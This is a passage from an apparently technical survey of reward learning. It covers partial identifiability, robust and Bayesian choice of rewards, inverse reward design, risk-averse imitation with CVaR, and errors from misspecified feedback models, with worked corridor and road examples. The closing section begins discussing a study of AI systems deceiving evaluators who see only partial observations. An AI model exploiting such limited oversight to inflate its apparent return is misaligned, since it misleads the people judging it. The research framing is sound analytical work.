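The guarantee depends on Slater's condition, which requires some reward r̄ to satisfy every constraint with room to spare, so that c_i(r̄) ≤ −ξ for some ξ > 0. Lazzati and Metelli then prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the prediction's loss under r* is at most I_F,g + ε and the reported half-width is within ε of I_F,g. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the algorithm needs at most

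|S| |A| H⁵ log(1/δ) / (ε² ξ²)

recorded trajectories of each policy and

|S| |A| H⁵ (|S| + log(1/δ)) / (ε² ξ²)

exploration episodes for each demonstrator's environment.

The role of ξ follows from a short argument. Suppose estimation shifts every constraint by at most e. The reward r_M that attains M may then fall just outside the estimated set. If we replace it by a weighted average of r_M and r̄, with a share of e/ξ for r̄, convexity gives

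c_i ≤ (1 − e/ξ) · 0 + (e/ξ) · (−ξ) = −e,

which is enough to compensate for the shift. The replacement changes the difference in return by at most 2H · e/ξ, since this difference always lies between −H and H for rewards between 0 and 1. An error of e in the constraints can thus become an error of order He/ξ in the answer. To get an accuracy of ε, the learner must make e about ξε/H, and estimating the constraints this accurately takes on the order of |S||A|H³/e² trajectories. Substituting for e gives the factor H⁵/(ε²ξ²).

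Slater's condition also excludes some common feedback. The loss J* − J^πE is never negative, so a demonstrator's constraint can have slack ξ only if t_i is at least ξ. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a perfectly optimal demonstrator, for whom t_i = 0. It also doesn't cover a comparison with known q, which requires an exact difference in return and leaves no slack. Neither piece of feedback in the corridor example above meets the condition, even though its two ends are easy to compute by hand. A user can widen such constraints a little, but a small widening gives a small ξ, which requires a large amount of data.

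Even for a small problem (12 states, 3 actions, 5 steps) with ε = ξ = 0.1, the first expression in the bound is about 1.1 billion trajectories per policy before constants and logarithms. The bound shows that the amount of data grows polynomially, but it is too loose to help plan an experiment.

### Simulations

Lazzati and Metelli test the method on a simulated road with three lanes. Each part of a lane holds a ball, a square, a triangle or nothing, which gives 12 states. A car can steer left, steer right or try to keep its lane, but where it ends up is partly random. An episode has five steps. A person called Alice values balls at 0.7, squares at 0.1 and triangles at 0.2. The task is to predict the difference in Alice's return between always steering right and always steering left. The true difference is 0.39.

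The learner has six pieces of feedback consistent with Alice's reward: one demonstrator, two policy comparisons and three trajectory comparisons. It has the exact policies and transition probabilities, so the remaining uncertainty comes from partial identifiability, not from sampling. After 1,200 iterations, which took a few seconds on a laptop, Rob-ReL found that the difference could be anything from −0.62 to 1.02. It returned the midpoint, 0.2, which is guaranteed to be wrong by at most 0.82. An arbitrary feasible reward could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

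The actual error was 0.19, well within the guarantee. But the range includes zero, so the six pieces of feedback did not show which policy Alice prefers. A learner that ignored the feedback and predicted no difference could have been wrong by at most 1.02, not much more than 0.82. The reward that produces the midpoint also describes Alice's preferences poorly. The version in *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* gives it as 0.62 for balls, 0.48 for squares and 0.02 for triangles, which values squares far too highly. Its errors partly cancel when these two policies are compared, but they might not for other policies.

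The same range gives a different uninformativeness if the learner has to choose one of the two policies instead of predicting a number. Choosing the policy that Alice really prefers loses at most 0.62, because the other policy is better by at most that much under any feasible reward. Choosing the other policy can lose 1.02. The best mixture chooses the first policy with probability 1.02/1.64, or about 62%, and loses at most 0.39. The uninformativeness of the six pieces of feedback is therefore 0.82 for predicting Alice's preference but 0.39 for choosing between the policies.

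The road experiment leaves out sampling error. The version for the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning Problems*, adds simulations in which Rob-ReL estimates policies and transitions from data. The table shows the errors Lazzati and Metelli report for the prediction and the half-width.

| Environment | Data | Error in prediction | Error in half-width |
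|---|---|---|---|
| 3 states, 3 actions, 5 steps | less | 0.07 ± 0.04 | 0.09 ± 0.05 |
| 3 states, 3 actions, 5 steps | more | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.02 ± 0.02 |
| 100 states, 10 actions, 15 steps | less | 0.13 ± 0.07 | 0.33 ± 0.19 |
| 100 states, 10 actions, 15 steps | more | 0.04 ± 0.03 | 0.06 ± 0.05 |

In the small environment, "less" means 50 recordings of each policy and 100 exploration episodes, and "more" means ten times as many of both. The bound suggests that errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so ten times as much data should make them about three times smaller. The results roughly match this. The errors in the large environment are about two to four times those in the small one, a far smaller increase than the bound would allow.

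The half-width deserves more attention than the prediction because users rely on it to decide whether to trust the result. With little data in the large environment, the half-width's error of 0.33 could make a prediction look much safer than it is. A cautious user would add a margin for estimation error to the reported half-width.

### Using uninformativeness to choose the next question

If the guaranteed error is too large and the learner can still ask for something, uninformativeness also provides a way to choose. Lazzati and Metelli define the information gain of a new piece of feedback f as

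I_F,g − I_(F∪{f}),g,

the amount by which it lowers the worst-case loss. The learner does not know the answer in advance, so it picks the question whose smallest gain over all possible answers is largest.

In the corridor example, where the prediction of 0 had a guaranteed error of 2, the learner could ask whether the person would rather reach cell 3 early or late in the longer corridor, with three presses in either case. The answer "early" means that x is at least 0, which leaves a range of −0.67 to 2 and a guaranteed error of 1.33. The answer "late" leaves a range of −2 to −0.67 and a guaranteed error of 0.67. The question therefore guarantees a gain of 0.67. Asking directly whether the person prefers stopping in cell 3 or pressing throughout guarantees a gain of 1, because either answer halves the range.

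Amin and Singh's greedy rule is also based on the least helpful answer, but it measures progress by the volume of the feasible set. It may therefore select questions about parts of the reward that have no effect on the application, and the information gain of such questions is zero. Information gain, however, is calculated for one question at a time. A learner that chooses questions by information gain therefore has no reason to ask either of two questions that are useless separately, even if the two together would be decisive.

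## Choosing for the average case

The worst-case rule treats a likely candidate and a barely credible one alike. A learner with some idea of each candidate's plausibility can weight the candidates accordingly and deploy the object with the smallest weighted average loss. Ramachandran and Amir derive such weights from demonstrations in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007).

The learner starts with a prior P(r), which describes how plausible each reward is before any data arrive. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator and a set D of observed state-action pairs, Bayes' rule gives the posterior

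P(r | D) ∝ P(r) · Π_((s,a)∈D) exp(β Q*(s, a; r)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b; r)).

Evaluating the posterior for a single reward requires solving a planning problem, because the formula contains Q*. Learners usually approximate the whole distribution with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the space of rewards that spends more time where the posterior is high. Each step of the walk requires solving a new planning problem.

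Suppose r_cell, r_press and r_0 have equal prior probability, and the learner sees one walk of three presses. With β = 1, their posterior probabilities are 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14 under the Boltzmann-rational model, and 0.35, 0.49 and 0.16 under the soft-optimal model. The table shows the resulting average regrets in the longer corridor, which has six cells and five steps.

| Policy | Average regret, Boltzmann-rational | Average regret, soft-optimal | Largest regret |
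|---|---|---|---|
| Press three times, then stay | 0.86 | 0.98 | 2 |
| Press at every step | 0.86 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Press three times, stay, press | 0.86 | 0.84 | 1 |

With the soft-optimal weights, the average rule selects the policy that presses at every step, while the worst-case rule selects one that hedges. With the Boltzmann-rational weights, the average rule ranks all policies equally, because r_cell and r_press have equal weight and each policy's regrets under them add up to 2.

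### Averaging reduces to planning with one reward

For planning, the average rule has a simple solution. Let w(r) be the weights, which sum to one, and let r̄ = Σ_r w(r) · r be the mean reward. The average regret of a policy π in the new environment is

Σ_r w(r) [J*(r; p') − J^π(r; p')] = Σ_r w(r) J*(r; p') − Σ_r w(r) J^π(r; p').

The first sum on the right does not depend on π, so the learner can ignore it. Since return is linear in the reward for a fixed policy, the second sum is

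Σ_r w(r) ⟨d^π, r⟩ = ⟨d^π, Σ_r w(r) · r⟩ = J^π(r̄; p').

Minimising average regret is therefore the same as maximising return under the mean reward. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (September 2025), Lazzati and Metelli give this proof with integrals instead of sums and credit the argument to Ramachandran and Amir.

The proof needs only linearity, so it works for any behavioural model and any transitions, and also when the policy must stay within a cost budget. The learner solves one ordinary planning problem, whereas finding the best policy for the worst case is computationally hard in general. Without a budget, some deterministic policy is always optimal, so the learner has no reason to randomise.

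Unlike the worst-case rule, the average rule gives the same policy whether we minimise regret or maximise return, so subtracting 1 from r_press at every step doesn't change the policy. Scale still matters, because doubling r_press doubles its influence on the mean.

The result does not hold for every loss function. When the loss is the absolute error in the predicted strength of a preference, the best prediction is the median of the possible differences in return. With the soft-optimal weights above, the median advantage of the walk over three "stay" actions is 1, but the mean reward gives 1.83.

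### A uniform prior favours some policies

Under partial identifiability, more demonstrations reduce the influence of the prior only where the data can distinguish rewards. All rewards that give the demonstrator the same policy have the same likelihood, so the data never change their relative weights. If the prior makes r_cell twice as plausible as its shaped copy, r_cell will still be twice as plausible after a million walks.

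Ramachandran and Amir proposed a uniform prior over the cube of rewards between −1 and 1, which looks neutral. Lazzati and Metelli show that it favours some policies over others. In their example, an agent in state 1 can stay there or move to state 2 for good. State 2 has two actions, and both keep the agent there. With a discount factor close to 1, the policy that stays in state 1 and prefers the first action in state 2 is optimal when

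r(1, stay) ≥ r(2, first) ≥ r(2, second).

The rewards that satisfy this condition fill a volume of 8/3 in a cube of volume 16, which is one sixth. By the same reasoning, the other policy that stays also gets a sixth, and the two policies that leave get a third each. Equal treatment would give each of the four deterministic policies a quarter.

Leaving gets more weight because state 2 offers two chances of a high reward. This would be the right conclusion about an agent whose rewards were drawn uniformly from the cube. Lazzati and Metelli call it a bias because they think a learner that knows nothing about the demonstrator should assign every policy equal prior probability. But starting from ignorance about rewards is different from starting from ignorance about policies, and neither is obviously more neutral.

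In a more extreme case, an agent can stay or switch between two states, and its reward depends only on the state. Switching at every step is optimal from both states only if the two rewards are equal, so a uniform prior gives this policy no weight. For a soft-optimal agent with one state, two actions and β = 1, the rewards in the cube that explain a 50:50 policy form a range of length 2, while those that explain a 1:2 policy form a range of length 1.31. Lazzati and Metelli also prove that for an optimal demonstrator the bias disappears on average if the transitions are themselves drawn at random, but a learner with one known environment can't rely on this.

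### Giving every policy the same weight

Their alternative limits the values and advantages that a reward produces instead of limiting the reward itself. It builds on the explicit form of the rewards that make a deterministic policy π optimal in every state, which with discounting reads

r(s, a) = v(s) − γ Σ_s' p(s' | s, a) v(s') − A(s, a),

where v(s) is the optimal value of state s and A(s, a) is the loss from choosing a instead of the action that π takes. Lazzati and Metelli require

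|v(s)| ≤ C_1 · c_π and A(s, a) ≤ C_2,

with constants C_1 and C_2 and a correction c_π for each policy.

The correction makes the volumes equal. With n states and k actions, the allowed values of v and A fill a box of volume (2C_1 c_π)^n · C_2^(n(k−1)). Converting v and A into a reward multiplies this volume by |det(I − γP_π)|, where P_π contains the transition probabilities between states under π. Setting

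c_π = |det(I − γP_π)|^(−1/n)

cancels this factor, so every deterministic policy gets a volume of (2C_1)^n · C_2^(n(k−1)). In the two-state example with γ = 0.9, the determinant is 0.01 for the policies that stay and 0.1 for those that leave. The value bound is thus 10 · C_1 for staying and about 3.2 · C_1 for leaving.

The noisy models need no correction because the policy already determines the advantages, which leaves only v free, and converting v to a reward scales volumes by the same factor for every policy. This requires every action to have probability at least π_min, and C_2 to be large enough to allow for that minimum.

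With suitable constants, the new set contains the original cube, but the prior now depends on the transitions where the learner happened to observe the demonstrator. A person observed in two cities would get two priors, even if their preferences were the same in both. Lazzati and Metelli also show that a prior treating policies equally in the old environment can favour some in the new one. They use the weights as a mathematical device for choosing between the extremes of an arbitrary reward and the worst case, not as beliefs about where r* comes from.

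### Mean rewards in closed form

With these weights, the mean of the feasible set has an explicit formula for each behavioural model. The table gives the formulas after scaling and shifting, which do not affect the ranking of policies in this discounted setting.

| Demonstrator | Mean reward for action a in state s |
|---|---|
| Optimal and deterministic | 1 for the demonstrated action and 0 for other actions in visited states; 1/k for every action in unvisited states |
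| Soft-optimal | log π^E(a \| s) |
| Boltzmann-rational | log π^E(a \| s) − max_b log π^E(b \| s) |

For an optimal demonstrator, the formula follows from the symmetry of the prior. The values v(s) are equally likely to be positive or negative, so they average to zero and the shaping terms disappear. The loss A(s, a) is zero for the demonstrated action and averages C_2/2 for any other. In an unvisited state, any of the k actions could have been the demonstrator's choice, so each has an average loss of (1 − 1/k) · C_2/2. Changing the sign, dividing by C_2/2 and adding 1 gives the values in the table.

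The formulas for noisy demonstrators assume that the demonstrator reaches every state. Here too the shaping terms average to zero, leaving only the part of the reward that the policy determines. In the original environment, planning with any of the three mean rewards gives a policy that is optimal for r*. For a noisy demonstrator, this policy is better than the demonstration because it leaves out the mistakes.

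These rewards need no planning during learning and no knowledge of the transitions. For an optimal demonstrator, the learner only has to see every state that the demonstrator can visit. With probability at least 1 − δ, it recovers the mean reward exactly from

log(|S_E| / δ) / p_min

trajectories, where S_E is the set of states the demonstrator can visit and p_min is the probability that a single trajectory includes the rarest of them. Each trajectory must have at least |S| steps. With 100 such states, p_min = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 76 trajectories are enough.

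The noisy models require estimates of the action probabilities as well. For a soft-optimal demonstrator, the stated bound for accuracy ε is

16 log²(4|S||A| / δ) / (ε² π_min p_min)

trajectories, and the bound for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator is about twice as large. With five actions, ε = 0.1, π_min = 0.01 and the other numbers as before, this comes to about 180 million trajectories. The logarithm of a small probability is very sensitive to errors, so rare actions account for much of the cost. The two lemmas in the proof actually combine to give π_min² in the denominator, which would raise the number another hundredfold. A standard bound on relative error would justify the dependence on π_min that the theorem states.

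### Replaying the demonstrator's actions

Lazzati and Metelli tested the mean rewards in 10 × 10 grids, where an agent can move in four directions or stay in place. In the new environment, each movement action takes the agent in the opposite direction. They assumed the demonstrator's policy was known exactly in the states the demonstrator visited.

The first demonstrator moved right for a few cells and then stopped. A planner with the mean reward repeated these actions in the same cells, although "right" now moved it left. It behaved much like a policy chosen to match the demonstrator's visitation distribution as closely as possible. The main difference was that the mean reward treats all visited cells alike, while the matching policy favours cells the demonstrator visited often. The two noisy models gave similar results.

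This difference mattered when an obstacle blocked the way. With a discount factor of 0.9, the matching policy went around the obstacle to reproduce the whole demonstration, while the soft-optimal mean reward led the agent to replay actions in nearby cells. With a discount factor of 0.99, the soft-optimal mean reward also led the agent around the obstacle.

Two other methods did worse at reproducing the demonstration. Copying the demonstrator in visited cells and acting at random elsewhere produced behaviour with little apparent purpose. Planning with a randomly drawn feasible reward produced a policy that bore little resemblance to the demonstration. These comparisons show how closely each policy resembles the demonstrator, which measures success only if the demonstrator valued the actions themselves. They do not measure regret, because the simulations do not specify a target reward.

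In the corridor, suppose the two actions swap effects, so that "right" leaves the agent where it is and "stay" moves it to the next cell. After one walk of three presses, the mean reward is 1 for "right" and 0 for "stay" in cells 0, 1 and 2. A planner with three steps therefore presses "right" three times and never leaves cell 0. This earns 3, the maximum, if the target is r_press, but 0 if the target is r_cell, where choosing "stay" three times would have earned 1.

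The average rule gives the opposite policy if the prior includes only rewards that depend on the cell where a step ends. Every such reward that fits the walk makes going to cell 3 optimal, and this remains true after the swap because the agent can still visit the same sequences of cells. The agent therefore goes to cell 3, which has no regret under r_cell but loses all 3 units of return under r_press.

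A prior symmetric in v selects the action over the place, because anything the agent might value about places averages to zero. This seems the wrong default for many human tasks. A driver, for example, turns the wheel to stay on the road, and would turn it the other way if the steering were reversed.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that if an optimal or Boltzmann-rational demonstrator visits every state, the mean reward makes the demonstrator's preferred actions optimal under any transitions. In every state, the preferred action earns the highest reward available anywhere, so no other plan can do better. Without a budget, the learner could have copied those actions directly. The soft-optimal formula differs slightly because it also attracts the agent to states where the demonstrator was decisive. An action with probability 0.99 reduces the reward by about 0.01, while an even choice between two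 actions reduces it by 0.69 whichever the agent takes.

Fu and colleagues restricted AIRL to state-only rewards to avoid the soft-optimal mean reward, log π^E(a | s). Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge this but justify the same reward as the minimiser of average regret when no further assumption is available. The two positions are consistent because the state-only restriction adds an assumption about what people value.

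### Inverse reward design

The mean reward also ignores uncertainty. A cell that is certainly worth 0 has the same mean as one that is equally likely to be worth −10 or 10. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example where this matters. A designer writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target and should prefer dirt to grass. The designer has not thought of lava, so the reward function does not penalise it.

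Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. Rewards are weighted sums of features, such as the type of terrain. If the designer writes weights w̃ and the intended weights are w*, the model is

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β ⟨w*, φ̃⟩),

where φ̃ contains the average features of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment. The designer is thus likely to write a reward that leads to good behaviour there. To get a posterior over w*, the learner must normalise over all the rewards the designer could have written, each with its own planning problem. One approximation samples some of these rewards. Another plans with w̃ in the training environment and treats the result as β demonstrations.

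The training environment contains no lava, so the written reward provides no evidence about lava's weight. If the prior for this weight is symmetric around zero, the posterior mean is zero, and a planner that uses the mean reward treats lava as neutral. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), which combines rewards written separately for several environments into one posterior, plans with the mean for simplicity and acknowledges that this ignores uncertainty.

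Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample weights w_1, …, w_N from the posterior and choose the trajectory with the highest worst-case return over the sample:

max_ω min_i ⟨w_i, φ(ω)⟩.

Like any rule that maximises the smallest return, this rule needs a reference point. Suppose the robot chooses between two actions, and we shift the features so that the second action's features are all zero. The robot then takes the second action unless the first is better under every sample. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried subtracting the reward of the initial state, the average reward of behaviour in training, and a measure of the total reward available. The average from training worked best, which they attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps.

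The minimum can be taken once for the whole trajectory or separately at every step. Separate minima are more conservative, since a different sample can be the worst one at each step. They were also much more reliable in the tests. With a single minimum, one sample has to contain a bad weight for every dangerous terrain at once.

The test maps were 5% lava. A robot that followed the written reward literally often crossed the lava, while the risk-averse robot mostly avoided it. In another test, two sensors gave matching readings during training but different readings on lava, which one of them registered as the target. The risk-averse robot went to the target that both sensors identified. The method also reduced lava crossings when the robot had only 50 numerical observations per cell and no feature for lava. All methods did worse when the reward used the output of a terrain classifier, which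 sometimes misclassified lava as the target.

A risk-averse robot avoids whatever the designer did not consider, which keeps it away from lava but also, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, from a giant pot of gold. They expected the posterior to be more useful for asking the designer follow-up questions than for risk-averse planning.

### Between the average and the worst case

The minimum over a sample also depends on its size. If the weight of lava has a standard normal distribution, the lowest of 10 draws is −1.5 on average, and the lowest of 1,000 is −3.2. A learner that takes more draws therefore becomes more cautious, although its beliefs have not changed.

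Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use a measure without this problem. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average over the worst outcomes, with α setting the share to leave out. At α = 0.95 it averages the worst 5%, which for the lava weight is about −2.1 for any large sample. Their method, BROIL, chooses the policy that maximises

λ · E[ψ(π, r)] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_α[ψ(π, r)],

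where ψ measures how well policy π does under reward r, and the expectation and CVaR are over the posterior. If ψ is the return, λ = 1 gives the policy for the mean reward. With λ = 0 and α close enough to 1, only the worst sampled reward counts.

For a finite sample of rewards, Brown and colleagues use the formula

CVaR_α[X] = max_σ { σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / (1 − α) }.

This turns the problem into a linear program over visitation distributions, with σ as an additional variable. A laptop can solve the program for thousands of states in a few hundred seconds. Optimising the 5% quantile itself would be NP-hard, and the quantile also doesn't measure how bad the outcomes beyond it are.

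In the longer corridor, let ψ be minus the regret, use the soft-optimal weights, and set α = 0.8. Pressing at every step has an average regret of 0.70 and a regret of 2 in the worst 20% of cases. The hedge has a higher average regret, 0.84, but a regret of only 1 in the worst 20%. The hedge is the better choice when λ is below about 0.88, so even modest concern about the tail outweighs its higher average regret here.

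Brown and colleagues first tested BROIL on a factory that must decide when to replace machine parts. Replacing them has a fairly predictable cost. Doing nothing is cheap on average but has a small chance of a very high cost, which grows as the machine ages. With 2,000 rewards sampled from the prior and α = 0.99, the policy for λ = 1 never replaced any parts. The policy for λ = 0 sometimes replaced them in the second and third of four stages of ageing and always did in the fourth. Intermediate values of λ greatly improved returns in the worst cases while giving up little expected return.

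The second test used a grid of white and red cells with unknown costs. A single demonstration stayed on white cells, and the agent had to act in a part of the grid that the demonstration did not cover. The policy for the mean reward took a shortcut through red cells. At λ = 0, the agent avoided red completely when ψ was the return minus the demonstrator's return. When ψ was the return alone, it crossed one red cell, because white cells could also have high costs and a short path limited the total. The user must therefore choose ψ, which defines what counts as a bad outcome, as well as λ.

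Both versions of BROIL had better tail performance than maximum-entropy learning and a worst-case method by Syed and colleagues. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the approach to continuous states and unknown transitions, and reports large gains over other imitation methods when few demonstrations leave the reward ambiguous.

In the grid test, however, Brown and colleagues scored every method on the same posterior samples that BROIL had optimised over. This avoids committing to one true reward, but it also gives BROIL an advantage and leaves the prior untested. CVaR limits the damage from rewards that are unlikely under the posterior, but not from a reward with almost no prior weight, such as that of the agent that switches at every step in the two-state example.

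## When the model of the feedback is wrong

Every guarantee so far requires the target reward r* to be in the feasible set R_F, which Lazzati and Metelli assume explicitly. If the behavioural model is false, which is called misspecification, r* may lie outside R_F, and the learner's calculations may not reveal this.

An invented extension of the road simulation shows how a wrong feedback model can mislead the learner. In Lazzati and Metelli's original simulation, the feedback showed only that the strength of Alice's preference between two policies was between −0.62 and 1.02, and the true value was 0.39. Suppose the learner asks Alice to compare these two policies many times, and she picks the first about 69% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, this corresponds to a difference in return of about 0.8. After allowing for sampling error, the learner concludes that the difference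 is at least 0.6. But Alice's β is 2, which means she answers more consistently than the learner assumes, and the same answers correspond to a difference of 0.39.

| Feedback | Range | Prediction | Reported largest error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original six pieces | −0.62 to 1.02 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| With the misread comparison | 0.60 to 1.02 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.42 |

The reported error falls to about a quarter of its previous value, while the actual error more than doubles. A user who needs an error below 0.25 would wrongly reject the first prediction and wrongly accept the second.

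The other rules for choosing a reward would not have helped. Every remaining reward predicts at least 0.6, so an arbitrary choice or a weighted average is also wrong by at least 0.21. A Bayesian learner with the same wrong β never rules out the truth, but as Alice gives more answers, its posterior concentrates around 0.78.

### A stricter model reports a smaller error

The same data can support several behavioural models. Lazzati and Metelli give the example of someone demonstrating safe driving. A learner could assume that the driver is optimal, soft-optimal, or within some loss t of optimal. Every reward that makes the driver optimal also makes the driver within t of optimal, so assuming optimality never gives a larger uninformativeness. They warn that a stricter, less realistic model reduces the error the learner can measure but increases the misspecification error, which the learner cannot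 measure.

Suppose a person in the original corridor likes pressing, with a reward of 0.3 per press, and doesn't care about cell 3. They press twice and then stop through inattention, which loses 0.3. The learner correctly assumes that only pressing matters, and must predict how much more reward this person gets from three presses than from three "stay" actions. The true difference is 0.9. If the learner assumes a loss of at most t, the rewards per press consistent with the person's behavior range from −t/2 to t.

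| Assumed t | Range | Prediction | Reported largest error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | −0.15 to 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.825 |
| 0.3 | −0.45 to 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| 0.5 | −0.75 to 1.5 | 0.375 | 1.125 | 0.525 |

With t = 0, the learner concludes that the person is indifferent and reports that no error is possible. The reported bound holds only when t is at least 0.3. A learner that selected the model with the smallest reported error would always choose t = 0, so uninformativeness does not help decide which model is true.

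Lazzati and Metelli accept a strict model as long as it seems realistic enough. If no realistic model has a small enough uninformativeness, they conclude that the data are insufficient for the application. A user can also start from the error they can tolerate. In this example, a tolerance of 0.5 requires t to be at most 0.22, and the user can then ask whether a loss that small is believable. Answering that requires knowledge about the person, because the two presses provide no evidence of whether the loss is that small.

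### What an empty feasible set reveals

If the constraints contradict each other, R_F is empty and at least one assumption must be false, but the contradiction alone does not show which. A comparison may be mistaken, a suboptimality bound may be too tight, or the space of rewards may be too narrow to contain r*.

Finding rewards that fit all the feedback is little reassurance that the feedback was read correctly. Many rewards still fit all of Alice's feedback after one comparison was misread. With the feedback that Rob-ReL accepts, the set of fitting rewards can never be empty, however wrong the feedback is, because the zero reward r_0 makes every demonstrator optimal and satisfies every hard comparison with equality. The range of possible preference strengths therefore always includes zero. A mistaken hard comparison could not have raised the lower end of Alice's range above zero, so the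 example needed a comparison that also measures strength.

Two opposite hard comparisons are still consistent with rewards under which the person is indifferent between the two options. The comparisons violate Slater's condition, but perfectly optimal demonstrations violate it too, so a violation does not prove a mistake.

Noisy models are even harder to contradict. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) points out that any policy that gives every action a positive probability is the softmax of some Q-function, and that every Q-function comes from some reward. The Boltzmann-rational model can therefore explain any such demonstrator in a single environment. A contradiction becomes possible if the learner restricts the rewards, for instance to functions of the state, or observes the demonstrator in two environments. In these cases, Cao and colleagues'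 equations usually outnumber the unknowns, so they may have no solution if the model is false.

The learner also cannot rely on the data alone to select the behavioural model. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to learn both the reward and the behavioural model from one data set.

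### Which errors are harmless

Let f be the behavioural model that the learner assumes and g the one the person follows. Each turns a reward into a policy. The learner sees the policy g(r*), where r* is the true reward, and returns some reward r̂ with f(r̂) = g(r*). Skalse and Abate (2022) call f robust to the difference between f and g if every such r̂ is equivalent to r* for the purpose at hand, whatever r* is. They also require that the learner would infer an equivalent reward if f were correct, and that f can produce every policy that g can. The table gives their results for two purposes in the training environment.

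| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | any, if all actions have positive probability and the best ones are the most probable | only a wrong β |
| Soft-optimal | no simple description | only a wrong β |
| Optimal, using every optimal action | none | none |

The first entry has a short proof. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, the learner assumes that the most probable actions in each state are the optimal ones. If they are, r̂ and r* have the same optimal policies. For example, if a person takes the best action 90% of the time and otherwise chooses at random, the learner would misjudge how bad the other actions are but still find the best one.

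Confusing the two noisy models can lead a learner to the wrong conclusion. Suppose a person in the corridor values reaching cell 3 at 1 and each press at −0.3, so walking there is optimal, with a return of 0.1. If this person is soft-optimal with β = 1, they make the first press only 49% of the time, because they may slip later and miss the cell. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers from this frequency that staying is better.

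The optimality model assumes that the demonstrator takes every optimal action and no others. If the demonstrator leaves out even one optimal action or includes one bad action, the learned reward has different optimal policies from the true reward.

A wrong β changes only the scale of the reward, so it preserves the ranking and can be harmless for planning. It can still harm prediction, as it did when it misled the learner about Alice, because the strength of a preference depends on scale.

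### Small errors in the discount factor or the transitions

The 2022 paper also proves that standard models cannot guarantee the right optimal policies if the learner has the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities. This result covers only exact agreement, and Skalse and Abate presumed at the time that small errors would lead to similar policies. Their 2024 paper shows that small errors do not guarantee similarity when it is measured by a STARC distance, which ranges from 0 to 1. However small the error in either parameter, the learned reward can be at a distance of 0.5 from the true reward, or arbitrarily close to 0.5, which is typical of two unrelated rewards.

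The argument for the discount factor uses potential shaping. The distance also depends on a discount factor, and since the person's and the learner's discount factors differ, it cannot match both.

If the discount factor used in the distance differs from the person's, shaping produces two possible target reward functions that lead to the same behaviour but are almost opposite according to the distance. The learner gives the same answer for both, so by the triangle inequality that answer is at least about 0.5 away from one of them. If the distance's discount factor differs from the learner's, two almost opposite answers fit the same behaviour, and at least one of them is that far from the target. The same argument applies to transition probabilities, with redistribution in place of shaping. Skalse and Abate expect these results to apply to most behavioural models, since shaping and redistribution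 don't change the behaviour that most models predict.

We can add numbers to the small environment that Skalse and Abate use to explain the theorem. An agent can go from s0 directly to s2 for no reward, or make a detour through s1 that earns u on the first step and w on the second. The person's discount factor is 0.91, and their choices show that the detour is better by 0.5. A learner that assumes 0.90 looks for rewards with u + 0.90w = 0.5. One solution is u = 900.5 and w = −1,000. With the person's real discount factor of 0.91, this reward makes the detour worse by 9.5, so it favours the wrong action.

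This example needs huge rewards. If u and w must be between −1 and 1, the learned value of the detour is off by at most 0.01. The error can be larger in longer tasks. With a discount factor of 0.90 and rewards in this range, the potentials that relate two feasible rewards can be as large as 20, so an error of 0.01 in the discount factor can distort the comparison by up to 0.2 per step. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards might avoid some of their negative results, if r* satisfies the restriction. In practice, the discount factor may be off by much more than 0.01, since published estimates for people vary widely.

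For transitions, they describe a grid with a slippery floor. An agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work similarly. Suppose one reward gives 1 for each of the three rightward moves, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both give the opposite amounts for the mirror-image moves to the left. On the slippery floor, both average 1 for trying to go right and −1 for trying to go left. On a firm floor, going right is better under the first reward and going left is better under the second. If the learner doesn't realise that the person's floor is slippery, it may infer the first reward when the second is the target. A robot that optimises the first reward on a firm floor then goes right and loses 1 per step under the target reward, when it could have gained 1 by going left.

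According to another theorem in the 2024 paper, no continuous behavioural model, including both noisy ones, is robust to arbitrarily small changes in the observed policy. This is less worrying than it sounds, because a mistake that is large in STARC distance can lose little reward. Suppose one of two actions is better by 0.02. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational person picks it 50.5% of the time. If the learner's estimate is 49.5%, it infers the opposite preference, which is at the maximum STARC distance of 1 from the true one, but acting on it loses only 0.02. STARC distance ignores scale, so reversing a tiny preference counts as much as reversing a strong one. For planning in an unchanged environment, regret is the better guide because it reflects the size of the loss.

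### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

The models so far assume that people know what they are judging. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study comparisons by evaluators who see only observations, such as a log file. An evaluator forms a belief about which trajectories could have produced the log and compares expected returns under that belief, with Bradley-Terry noise. If observations are deterministic, a learner that assumes full knowledge infers the apparent return

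G_obs(ω) = E[G(ω'; r*)],

where ω' ranges over the trajectories that the evaluator considers possible after seeing the log of ω.

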